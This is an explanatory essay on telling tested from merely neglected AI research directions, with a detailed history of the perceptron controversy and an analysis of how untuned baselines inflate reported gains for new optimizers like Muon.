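# How to tell whether an AI research direction has been tested or only neglected

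## What counts as testing a research direction

A research direction in artificial intelligence (AI) is a family of methods built on a central idea that researchers can try in many versions. Two such directions are programming a machine with explicit logical rules and letting it learn from examples. Researchers drop directions for reasons ranging from repeated failure to the end of a grant, and some dropped directions later succeed. Work on neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI systems, shrank after a 1960s dispute over an early version, the perceptron, and then recovered. Researchers now argue over alternatives to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, so the question of which other dropped ideas deserve a second chance is also about money.

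### Basic terms

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a picture, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable numerical strength, called a parameter. Training sets these parameters. The network produces an output for an example, then the training program measures the error and nudges each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this thousands or millions of times. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model.

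A hyperparameter is a setting that researchers choose rather than one the network learns, such as the learning rate (the size of each update to the network) or the number of examples per step. A bad choice can make a good method look useless. A baseline is the established method that researchers compare a new one against. A benchmark is a fixed task with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare scores from different methods.

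*The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti et al., 2026) describes an experiment that has all of these parts. An AI agent was asked to improve Muon, a recent rule for computing the nudges, on a benchmark that trains a language model of 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps. The baselines were Muon and AdamW, the long-dominant rule. After more than 40 runs, the agent had a version that scored about 5% better than Muon and 8% better than AdamW. Roughly 2 points of the 5 came from adding weight decay, a routine technique that the benchmark's code for Muon lacked, and the other 3 came from a change to the rule itself. The agent could separate the two contributions because it had changed one thing per run.

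### Directions and attempts

That experiment was an attempt, meaning one concrete effort to make a direction work, with its own implementation, budget and measure of success. It covered one network design and one dataset, and Zimmer and colleagues decline to draw definitive conclusions from it. A direction can't be scored directly, because somebody has to pick a network, a dataset and a dozen settings before its central idea yields a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

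The philosopher Imre Lakatos built a theory of science around the same distinction. He evaluated research programmes, each a sequence of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims and differ in the auxiliary assumptions around it. Astronomers can't predict how the night sky will look from Newton's laws alone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* points out; they also need assumptions about the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. When a prediction fails, they can change those assumptions and keep the laws.

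Researchers are sometimes right to keep a central claim after a prediction based on it has failed every test. If the Earth circles the Sun, nearby stars should shift a little against distant ones over the year. Astronomers looked for this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his system in 1543. He was right that the Earth circles the Sun, but they did not find the shift because it was too small for any instrument before 1838 to detect.

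Lakatos knew that a rule letting people keep the core after every failure would excuse endless stubbornness. He proposed that each new version should predict something its predecessors and rivals did not, and that some of those predictions should come true. He called a programme that meets both conditions "progressive" and one that only explains away its last failure "degenerating", though he insisted that a degenerating programme can recover. These criteria fit AI only loosely, because an AI direction is often a bet that something will work and only partly a theory about the world. It is still useful to ask whether successive attempts got better in ways their designers had predicted, or whether the designers just offered a new excuse each time.

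Some automated research systems don't make this distinction. *EvoScientist* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that proposes ideas, tests them and keeps a memory of what failed. If the agents find no working code within a preset budget, or if the new method scores below the baseline, the system records the proposal as an unsuccessful direction and consults that entry when it generates later ideas. The entry includes the suspected reason for the failure, but a single attempt is enough to create it. All other proposals go into one category that mixes validated ideas with inconclusive ones. This may be a sensible way to save compute, but it produces an unreliable record of which directions do not work.

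### The joint-test problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic account of why one failure settles so little. The logic has three steps:

1. If the idea is right and all the supporting assumptions hold, the experiment will give a certain result.
2. The experiment does not give that result.
3. So the idea is wrong, or at least one supporting assumption is.

The third step does not single out the idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes Duhem as saying that the physicist learns that "at least one of the hypotheses constituting this group is unacceptable". Duhem's example was Léon Foucault's experiment on the speed of light. The particle theory of light implied that light travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the opposite, and Foucault's result favored the wave theory. Duhem argued that the result refuted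 the particle theorists' system as a whole, including their assumptions about how water acts on the particles, and that physicists who wanted to could have rebuilt a particle theory to fit the result.

A machine learning experiment tests the central idea together with the code, hyperparameters, data, hardware and scale of the run. Chance also affects the result, since most training starts from random numbers.

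Take an invented case. A team suspects that a network would translate long documents better if it could write notes to itself and read them later. The team adds a notebook to a small network, trains it for two days and runs a translation benchmark. The baseline scores 30 and the notebook network scores 27. At least three stories fit that result:

- The code has a bug. It wipes the notebook after every sentence, so the network never had any notes to read.
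- The learning rate is wrong. The team copied it from the baseline, and a network with a notebook needs smaller nudges.
- The idea is wrong. Notes do not help with translation.

The score would be 27 in all three cases, so running the same program again won't show which one is true. The team could instead give the network a task that is impossible without a notebook, such as repeating a list of names from ten pages earlier. If the network fails at that too, the team should suspect the code first. If it passes, the team can try ten learning rates. If all ten give scores around 27, the idea starts to look bad, at least for small networks trained for two days, though nobody has yet tried a larger one.

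Laboratory scientists would call the list-of-names task a positive control, a test of whether the apparatus can produce an expected response. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) recommends such controls for automated laboratories, along with repetition on different equipment, and notes that the most informative next step may be a quality check rather than another test of the theory.

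Such bugs do get mistaken for evidence against a method. The agent that Zimmer and colleagues used once ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". When it checked again, it found that the code was storing a large matrix unnecessarily. Without the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. Zimmer and colleagues now tell the agent to treat a crash as a bug, not as evidence of a bad idea, and to use small runs only to catch bugs.

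Several failures can also share one cause. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (Wang, 2026) describes an agent that had to predict one person's brain-wave recordings from another's. The agent tried three versions of a neural network, and each ran out of time on an ordinary processor. A second agent, whose job was to write up failures, treated the three as a single failed route and recommended plain linear regression, which passed. That was good advice for the task, but the three failures provide almost no evidence about neural networks as a research direction, since none of the runs finished.

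When a direction fails, the idea itself is often at fault. *Unsatz* (2026) examines 490 episodes in which AI agents failed to discover the hidden structure of a test world. Because the experimenters knew the true structure, they could fit it to the data that each agent had collected. In 268 episodes (55%), the fit passed the hidden tests, which means that the agent's experiments were good enough but its hypothesis was wrong. Swapping hypotheses between agents supports the same conclusion. In 197 of the failed episodes, another agent, GPT, had solved the same world. GPT's hypothesis passed on the failing agent's data in 180 of them, while the failing agent's hypothesis passed on GPT's data in only 11. The remaining 45% of the 490 episodes do not show that the experiments were inadequate, because the true structure passed in only 61% of the episodes that agents had solved. Researchers judging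 a real dropped direction do not know the true structure, so they cannot copy the method in full, but they can still change one part at a time.

How long to keep looking for the bug is a matter of judgment. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a "top-down belief" about how AI has to work sustains a researcher when experiments contradict it. Good ideas do survive early failures this way, but so do bad ones. Astronomers were highly confident in Newton's theory both when Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit and when Mercury did, and each time they assumed that an unseen planet was the cause. They found Neptune in the first case, but the planet they proposed in the second, Vulcan, did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein.

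### What the evidence was, and why people stopped

Why people stopped working on a research direction is a separate question from what evidence exists for and against its central claim, though the two are easy to confuse. A group may lose its funding just after a decisive failure. The loss of funding then explains why the group stopped, but the failure still counts as evidence against the claim. Or a whole field may leave because of one widely read negative result that turns out to come from a single small run.

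Some sociologists of science start from Duhem's point that evidence never dictates which assumption to give up, and argue that career interests, loyalties and the pursuit of influence determine the choice instead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Larry Laudan objected that this argument moves from a weak claim, that logic permits a scientist to keep any idea whatever happens, to the much stronger claim that keeping it is as reasonable as dropping it. The weak claim is true and nearly trivial, but the stronger one doesn't follow from it. So for anyone who wants to revive an old direction, proof that people left it for social reasons removes one argument against it, but isn't an argument for it. For the same reason, "neglected" here means only that a direction has received little work, whatever the cause, and includes many ideas that are bad.

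### Five verdicts

Answering the question about evidence requires more options than "failed" and "did not fail". It also requires the idea of a fair trial, which is an attempt that would probably have succeeded if the direction's central claim were true. The examples in the table are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted within a stated scope | Fair trials failed under conditions that someone can name | Four teams tune notebook networks with care and none beats the baseline on short news articles |
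| Tried inconclusively | Attempts exist, but none of them could settle the matter | A student trains one notebook network for two days, gets a poor score and graduates |
| Untried | Nobody has run an attempt on the central claim | A 1994 paper proposes networks that rewire themselves, and nobody builds one |
| Overtaken | The direction kept improving, but a rival improved faster | One speech recognizer cuts its errors by a tenth each year, a rival halves its own, and users switch |
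| Absorbed | The central idea lives on inside other methods under another name | Research on "self-checking programs" ends, and later coding tools all test their own output |

The scope in the first verdict is essential. Four failures on short news articles don't show whether a direction works on long contracts, and a direction can be refuted for small networks but untried for large ones. Wang builds a similar restriction into the failure records that the agents share. Each record includes whether the failure is local, tied to certain conditions or general, and whether the result contradicted the claim or was inconclusive.

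Refuting an idea also takes a lot of work. King holds that a negative result is interpretable only if the experiment was sensitive enough to detect the predicted effect, and that an inconclusive result should be recorded as inconclusive, with a note of what further measurement would resolve it. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a convincing negative result often takes stronger controls than a small improvement does. Few researchers have a reason to put that effort into an idea they are about to abandon, so "tried inconclusively" is probably the right verdict on many directions thought to have failed.

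A research direction has been "overtaken" when another has progressed faster. The slower one may have had little room to improve, or it may have had a tenth as many people working on it, and researchers switching to the faster one does not show which.

Whether a direction counts as "absorbed" depends on what one takes its central idea to be. Self-play, in which AI agents improve by competing with one another, is an example. Sutskever told Patel that the older form was too narrow, good mainly for skills such as negotiation and strategy, but that self-play "did find a home" in setups where one model looks for mistakes in another's work. He granted that one could say this is not exactly self-play. The direction was absorbed if its central idea is competition between agents. But what first attracted Sutskever was learning from compute alone, without any outside data, and the newer setups do not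 obviously continue that idea.

### Questions to ask of any dropped direction

1. Why did people leave, and what evidence did they have at the time?
2. Was the comparison fair, with as much care spent on the baseline's settings as on the new method's, and the reverse?
3. Was the trial large enough, in compute, data and time, for the idea to show an effect if it works?
4. Did the available hardware and software, or plain habit, favor a rival?
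5. Which attempts never reached publication, and how much work has the direction really received?
6. If the central claim were true, how likely were these attempts to succeed, and how far should their failure lower confidence in it?

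## Finding out why a direction was dropped: the perceptron case

People still repeat the usual one-sentence account of why researchers gave up on neural networks. Senator (2026) gives it in a parenthesis in *Implications for AI Research*, published in the proceedings of AAAI-26, one of the main AI conferences. It says that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that these early networks could not compute a simple function called exclusive-or. The paper is about the expert systems of the 1980s and mentions perceptrons only in passing, but most people learn why a research direction was dropped from passing remarks like this.

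The sentence combines a proof, a date and a cause, and any of them could be wrong on its own. Anyone who wants to check such a story needs answers to four questions:

1. What did the critics show, and about which version of the idea?
2. When did each group leave? A result can't explain a departure that came before anyone knew of it.
3. Where did the money go, and did it move before or after the result?
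4. Who told the story afterwards, and what did they stand to gain?

Papers from the period are better evidence than later memories, because nobody writing in 1962 knew how things would turn out. Both kinds of evidence exist for perceptrons. In his Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran compared papers from the 1960s with interviews with many of the people who wrote them. He met most of these people in the United States in 1989.

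### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt built the first perceptron, the Mark I, at Cornell with money from the US Navy. It had 400 light sensors in a 20 by 20 grid. The sensors fed 512 association units, each wired at random to at most 40 sensors, and the association units fed 8 output units. A unit adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by the strength (or weight) of its connection, and fires if the total exceeds a threshold. Training changed only the weights between the association units and the outputs, which is why people call the machine a single-layer perceptron.

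Rosenblatt proved that if any setting of a perceptron's weights solves a task, the training rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections. The theorem does not guarantee that such a setting exists.

The Navy presented the project to the press in July 1958 with a simulation on an IBM 704 computer. The program was shown squares on the left or right of its field and identified the side correctly in 97 of 100 trials. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. The task made the perceptron look more capable than it was. The perceptron classed two images as similar when they covered much the same part of the retina, so it could tell left from right without recognizing squares. Olazaran shows that Rosenblatt acknowledged this limitation in print several times, although popular histories mainly describe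 the boasting.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Minsky and Papert worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on symbolic AI, the rival approach, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules. In the introduction to their book *Perceptrons* (1969), they complained that people used words like "local" and "global" too loosely to answer questions about computing machines, and they set out to provide a theory instead. Their main question was what a perceptron can compute if each association unit receives input from only a small part of the retina.

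The smallest failure involves one unit and two inputs. Exclusive-or gives 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the connections have weights a and b and the unit fires when its total exceeds a threshold t. Then exclusive-or requires all of the following:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must not fire the unit, so 0 ≤ t.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must fire it, so a > t.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must fire it, so b > t.
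- Inputs 1 and 1 must not fire it, so a + b ≤ t.

Adding the second and third lines gives a + b > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so a + b > t, which contradicts the last line. No weights work, so more training can't help. Geometrically, the four input pairs are the corners of a square, and the unit divides them with a straight line. Exclusive-or puts opposite corners in the same class, and no straight line can separate one opposite pair from the other.

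Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the problem. In Olazaran's example, each input connects to both the hidden unit and the output unit with weight 1. The hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it fires only when both inputs are on, and it connects to the output unit with weight −2. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5.

| Inputs | Total at hidden unit | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
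|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

All of this was known before 1969. J. K. Hawkins had used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of single-layer networks in a 1961 review article. *Notes for a talk on the history of neural networks* (Liu, 2024) traces the general remedy to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks without loops can compute any function from yes-or-no inputs to yes-or-no outputs.

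The book's more serious results concern whole retinas. Parity extends exclusive-or to any number of inputs and is odd when an odd number of them are active. Minsky and Papert defined the order of a perceptron as the largest number of inputs connected to any one association unit. As the textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert’s Analysis* words it, their parity theorem is that parity on n bits requires order n. At least one unit must therefore take input from the whole retina, which defeats the purpose of combining many small local observations. The Mark I had 400 sensors and no unit connected to more than 40 of them, so it could not have computed the parity of its own retina with any choice of weights.

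The proof uses symmetry. Parity depends only on m, the number of active inputs, so averaging the perceptron's weighted sum over every reordering of the n inputs still gives the right answers. If each unit depends on at most k inputs, this average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, it must be at or below the threshold for m = 0, above it for m = 1, at or below it again for m = 2, and so on up to m = n. That takes n crossings, and a polynomial of degree k can cross a given level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

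Minsky and Papert proved something similar for connectedness, or whether a figure is all one piece. One of their arguments covers perceptrons whose units each see only a small patch. It uses a long figure in two pieces, which a small change at either end would join, but which would still be in two pieces if both changes were made. No unit sees both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the total at the output. If each amount alone is enough to push the total over the threshold, both together must be as well, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected. The arithmetic is the same as for exclusive-or. They added that an ordinary serial computer can check connectedness with very little memory.

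Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in a 1970 review that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. The cover of *Perceptrons* shows two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which is which. This is a fair defense of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but it would not have reassured anyone who wanted a useful machine.

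### What they did not prove

All of these theorems are about machines with one layer of adjustable weights. The book discusses networks with more layers in a short passage, which Olazaran quotes. Minsky and Papert saw no reason to think that the perceptron's virtues would carry over to these networks, and offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". In the same sentence, they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem.

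O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Given what multilayer networks now do, that is hard to dispute, but the passage did present the judgment as an intuition. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, unintentionally shows why a reader in 1969 should have given it limited weight. He recalls that when he and Minsky tried to prove their intuitions about perceptrons, it sometimes took years, and some of the intuitions turned out to be seriously flawed. Perceptrons were the simplest machines in the family, and both men had studied them for a long time, so their guess about more complicated machines deserved even less trust.

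### Who left, and when

Three American groups did most of the early work on neural network machines. Two had gone before the book came out.

| Group | Machine | What the group did next | Reasons its members gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Research Institute (SRI), under Charles Rosen | Minos | Moved to symbolic AI and robotics in about 1965–66 | No way to train a second layer; money running out; symbolic AI looked more interesting |
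| Stanford University, under Bernard Widrow | Madaline | Moved to signal processing in about 1965–66 | No way to train a second layer; signal processing was succeeding |
| Cornell, under Rosenblatt | Mark I, later Tobermory | Stayed with perceptrons until Rosenblatt died in 1971 | |

In a single-layer machine, a wrong answer shows which output unit erred, so the training rule can specify which weights to change and in which direction. A hidden unit has no right answer of its own, so when the output is wrong, the fault may lie with any of the hidden units or with the weights that combine them. The units of the 1960s were also either on or off, so a slight change to a hidden unit's weight usually left the output unchanged, and the trainer could not tell whether the change was a step in the right direction.

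Widrow's group tried a workaround. When the network gave a wrong answer, the procedure changed as few first-layer units as it could, choosing those that needed the least adjustment, and turned to the second layer only if that failed. In 1962 Widrow reported success with three units in the first layer and one in the second, but had no guarantee that the method would work in general. Widrow later told Olazaran that the group had "tried, and tried, and tried" to train several layers and stopped because it had not succeeded.

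Documents from the 1960s support Widrow's 1989 recollection, which on its own could be a rationalization, especially since he was by then a leading figure in the revived field. Hawkins's 1961 review says that nobody had found general criteria for teaching the intermediate layers. Rosenblatt's 1962 book lists an efficient training scheme for the earlier connections as an open problem. Nils Nilsson of the SRI group wrote in 1965 that no efficient rule existed for training all the layers of a layered machine.

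The two groups that left also had promising work to move to. Widrow's training rule worked very well on a single unit without a threshold. With such a unit, an antenna could learn to ignore a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used the same technique to clean up telephone lines. By 1989, according to Widrow, even the cheapest modems had a chip running the rule. So another field absorbed part of the early work while people were calling the whole direction a failure. At SRI, Rosen's group hired Bertram Raphael, a student of Minsky's, who taught them LISP, the programming language of symbolic AI. They then built a mobile robot named Shakey.

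This does not completely clear Minsky and Papert of blame, because their criticism began to matter before their book was published. Minsky and Rosenblatt had argued in front of conference audiences since the late 1950s, and Minsky published several of the objections in 1961. He also consulted for SRI. The researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments had an effect by the mid-1960s. Still, Widrow and Nilsson knew without a theorem that their second layer would not learn, because they had spent years failing to train it.

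Rosenblatt had experimented with a second layer of association units and claimed that it generalized considerably better, but openly admitted that the mathematics was obscure and the main problems unsolved. In the late 1960s Rosenblatt was still working on Tobermory, a perceptron meant to see, hear and speak, but by then had almost nobody left to collaborate with.

### Where the money went

According to a history in Communications of the ACM, the US Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, and the Air Force and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky's early work at MIT. This balance changed when the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began to fund AI on a larger scale. The historian James Fleck, whom Olazaran cites, estimated that ARPA provided about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA concentrated the money at a few symbolic AI centers,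 chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford.

Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at ONR, told Olazaran that in the 1960s ONR had funds at the level of $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. But Richard O'Brien, a Cornell colleague of Rosenblatt's, said in a tribute after his death that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year only a few years before. The two figures are hard to reconcile, and neither is a sound basis for an argument on its own. O'Brien may have been adding up grants from several agencies. Rosenblatt also ran projects on memory in rats and on detecting planets around other stars, so some of the money may not have been for perceptrons.

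The timing of the funding decline is clearer. Denicoff was certain that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. Growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, and agencies had begun to ask for practical results, which Rosenblatt wasn't offering. O'Brien blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required research in the Pentagon's 1970 budget to have direct military relevance. So the book did not start the decline, although it is unlikely to have helped.

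Papert admits that there was "some hostility" behind the research, and says it was driven partly by seeing funds and effort go into misleading attempts to apply networks to practical problems. This is a reason to read the "sterile" passage with suspicion, but not to doubt the theorems, since anyone can check a proof without knowing who stood to gain from it.

The funders doubted that more money would have saved the direction. Marshall Yovits, who had backed Rosenblatt at ONR, thought a large machine would have been pointless at the time. Denicoff had heard too many researchers say that one more year and one more million dollars would have been enough. Most of them were presumably wrong, and a funder could not easily tell which ones were right.

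### Who told the story

Symbolic AI researchers wrote the first account of their contest with neural networks, and they began before it was over. *Computers and Thought*, the most important early collection of AI papers, appeared in 1963. Its editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, said they favored symbolic work because progress on the neural side was "barely discernible". In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of symbolic AI, counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for their own, but that absence is weak evidence when the competitors have lost their funding.

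The people who revived neural networks in the 1980s also had a story about why the research had been dropped. Papert retells it as a fairy tale in which two daughter sciences compete for the favor of Lord DARPA (ARPA's later name), and Minsky and Papert are the huntsmen sent to kill Snow White. The story helped the revivers because it made neural networks seem a better investment than they would have if the research had simply stalled.

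Minsky and Papert also adjusted their account as circumstances changed. In 1981, with networks still out of favor, Minsky told the journalist Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons and that their book put a stop to them. By 1988, when networks were back in favor, Papert stressed that more than half the book reported favorable findings, and wrote that AI researchers had appropriated it as proof that networks were universally bad. Papert may well be right about how people misread the book, but the timing of his correction is a reason for some caution.

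### Two explanations

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) re-examines Minsky and Papert's proofs and arguments and how people received them. In the official version, Minsky and Papert had shown that progress was impossible and that researchers had to abandon the approach. Olazaran argues that this version resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own system for allocating resources and a need for legitimacy. The results had remained open to more than one interpretation among researchers who knew the subject.

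Yuxi Liu, who has also written about the controversy, treats the technical obstacle as the main cause. In Liu's account, most researchers had already left because they could not train networks with several layers. The direction was dropped because it could not scale, and it revived in the 1980s when backpropagation removed that obstacle. Backpropagation is a training rule that starts from the error at the output and works backward through the network, calculating how much each hidden weight contributed. It needs units whose output varies smoothly, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the result.

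Liu has the stronger case on why people left, and the best evidence for it comes from Olazaran's own interviews. Olazaran's thesis adopts a principle from the sociology of science that technical superiority is the outcome of a controversy and so can never be its cause. That goes too far, because Widrow's second layer failed to learn while the controversy was still open, and more allies in Washington would not have changed that.

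Olazaran is more convincing on what happened next. The result that a single layer can't compute parity didn't imply that neural networks were a dead end, but people drew that conclusion, and it was easier to draw in a field whose leading laboratories all worked on the alternative. Liu's explanation also leaves open the possibility that a larger community would have found backpropagation sooner. The lack of a training rule meant only that a few small groups hadn't found one by 1966, and those groups were short of computers (SRI got its first one for simulations in June 1964).

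Minsky and Papert refuted single-layer perceptrons within a stated scope, which covered tasks such as parity and connectedness when each unit sees only part of the picture. Researchers had also tried multilayer perceptrons, but the results were inconclusive. The official history treated both kinds as refuted.

### Could anyone have afforded a fair trial in 1970?

Even if somebody in 1970 had known about backpropagation, computers might still have been too slow or too expensive for anyone to show that it worked.

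The first is exclusive-or, which Papert says a network from the 1980s learned after 2,232 presentations of an input pair. The network is tiny, so 100 arithmetic operations per presentation is a reasonable estimate, for a total of about 220,000. The IBM 704 that Rosenblatt used in his 1958 demonstration, a $2 million machine, could do several thousand operations a second, so it would have needed about a minute.

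NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce written English, is a more impressive target. It had about 18,600 weights. In one well-known run, it made about 50 passes through a text of roughly 1,000 words, processing about 250,000 letters in total. At six operations per weight per letter, that comes to about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ operations. TD-Gammon, a 1992 program that learned backgammon by playing against itself, needed about 2 × 10¹³.

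The fastest computer on sale in 1970 was the CDC 7600. It cost about $5 million and performed roughly 10 million operations a second in practice, or about $500,000 for each million operations a second. Spread over five years of continuous use, the $5 million comes to about $2,740 a day.

| Task | Operations | Time on a CDC 7600 | Share of purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or | 2.2 × 10⁵ | 0.02 seconds | Under 1 cent |
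| NETtalk | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ | 47 minutes | About $90 |
| TD-Gammon | 2 × 10¹³ | 23 days | About $63,000 |

These figures leave out staff, electricity and idle time, so a computing center would have charged more, perhaps several times more. They also cover only one run, and the first run rarely works. A group that relied on ONR money could not have afforded TD-Gammon, since one run would have cost more than Denicoff's $40,000 to $50,000. Ten runs would have taken an ARPA-sized budget. But NETtalk would have been affordable even with a hundred failed runs, and a computer a tenth as fast could have trained it overnight.

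A researcher in 1970 would not have known that a network of NETtalk's size was worth trying. The machines of the day also suited step-by-step symbolic programs better than networks, an example of what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery. Even so, the price of computing did not rule out a fair test. The field lacked a rule for training multilayer networks, and without one the attempts of the 1960s were likely to fail whether or not such networks could work. Their failure should therefore have lowered confidence in the idea only slightly.

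## Checking whether the comparison was fair

The multilayer networks of the 1960s failed because nobody knew how to train them. Most methods proposed today can be trained, and whether researchers pursue them depends on how they score against a baseline. That score reflects the chosen settings as well as the method. If the inventors of a method spend months tuning its hyperparameters but run the baseline only once, with values copied from an old paper, they may well report an advantage even when their method is no better.

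The tuning gap is the part of a reported advantage that disappears once someone tunes the baseline as carefully as the new method. The surviving share is the fraction of the advantage that remains. In Zimmer and colleagues' experiment with Muon, 2 points of the 5% gain came from adding weight decay. Those 2 points were a tuning gap, so the surviving share was about 60%.

Poor tuning can also make a good method look ineffective. Stochastic gradient descent, the simplest rule for training a network, has a reputation for being unsuitable for language models. But according to the documentation of the software project Forgather, Marek and colleagues report that it trains them stably, even on one example at a time, if researchers scale its settings properly.

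### Eleven optimizers, each tuned separately

The best evidence on tuning gaps comes from optimizers, the rules for updating a network's weights. AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight separately, based on that weight's recent history. It also applies weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step to keep weights from growing too large. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix, or grid of numbers, and adjusts the whole update at once. The raw update is usually large in a few directions and small in the rest, and Muon makes these sizes more equal.

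Many papers have claimed that their optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, yet most companies kept using AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these optimizers against AdamW. They suspected that AdamW had been poorly tuned in the earlier comparisons. Several of the papers had run it with the settings that OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020. When Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in those settings, a model with about 100 million parameters trained up to twice as fast, which is as large a gain as most of the new optimizers were claimed to offer.

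Giving every optimizer the same settings does not solve the problem. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a fairly similar optimizer. Kron, which works on whole matrices as Muon does, needed about 0.5 to beat AdamW, so anyone who tried it at the conventional 0.1 could have written it off. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned all eleven separately, in three phases:

1. They took one setting at a time, tried every value on a grid, and kept a change only if it lowered the loss (the model's error on text it had not seen) by more than 0.003. They repeated this until no change helped, for six combinations of model size and amount of data.
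2. They picked out the settings whose best value shifts with size or data, and tuned only those on six more combinations.
3. They fitted a formula to the best values from the first 12 combinations and used it to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A full search for AdamW at that size showed that the formula came within 0.003 of the best loss.

Small improvements in loss can matter a great deal. In one of these searches, doubling the warm-up period and halving the batch size cut AdamW's loss by about 1%, from 3.298 to 3.263. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated compute. By that conversion, AdamW's 1% improvement corresponds to a change of about 20% in compute.

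Wen and colleagues defined an optimizer's speedup as how many times as much text AdamW would need to reach the same loss, so a speedup of 1.4× means AdamW would need 1.4 times as much. The models had 130 million, 300 million, 520 million or 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the standard amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Speedup over tuned AdamW |
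|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× on the smallest models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× on the smallest models, about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars, Cautious AdamW | 2× | Under 1.2× on average for optimizers that treat each weight separately |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant speedup below 0.5 billion parameters |

Soap's claim held up best on small models, and its inventors were among the few to tune the baseline separately. Sophia's inventors also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text. AdamW's best learning rate was much lower with that code than with properly shuffled text, so their baseline was weak by other researchers' standards even after tuning.

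At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining speedup no longer improved performance on practical tasks. With the most data, AdamW averaged 67.15 across ten benchmarks and Muon averaged 66.98. Wen and colleagues extrapolated the trend and predicted that the two scaling curves would cross, with Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Rankings also changed within a single training run. Researchers usually lower the learning rate toward the end, and the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times as it falls. Some optimizers improve quickly at first and then level off, and a poor choice of weight decay can produce the same pattern. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing only finished runs. Even then, the best optimizer depended on how much text the models were trained on. Muon did best with one to four times the standard amount, but Soap and Kron did better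 than Muon with eight times.

### Calculating a surviving share

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured the tuning gap for a single change to Muon, taken from *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026). Ordinary weight decay shrinks a weight at each step by the learning rate times a fixed coefficient. In the scaled version, the coefficient falls in proportion to the learning rate. When the learning rate is a tenth of its peak, ordinary decay is at a tenth of its peak strength and scaled decay is at a hundredth.

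Xin first compared the two at one shared setting, taken from a formula Microsoft had developed for a much larger model. The score was bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Scaled decay won by 0.0350. Xin then tuned the learning rate and the strength of decay for each version and trained both again at their best settings, with four random seeds (starting points for the random numbers). Its advantage fell to 0.0026.

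- Surviving share: 0.0026 ÷ 0.0350 = 7.4%
- Tuning gap: 0.0350 − 0.0026 = 0.0324, or about 93% of the original advantage

At the shared setting, scaled decay appeared to need 34% less compute for the same result, making it 1.52 times as efficient. After tuning, it needed 3% less, making it 1.03 times as efficient.

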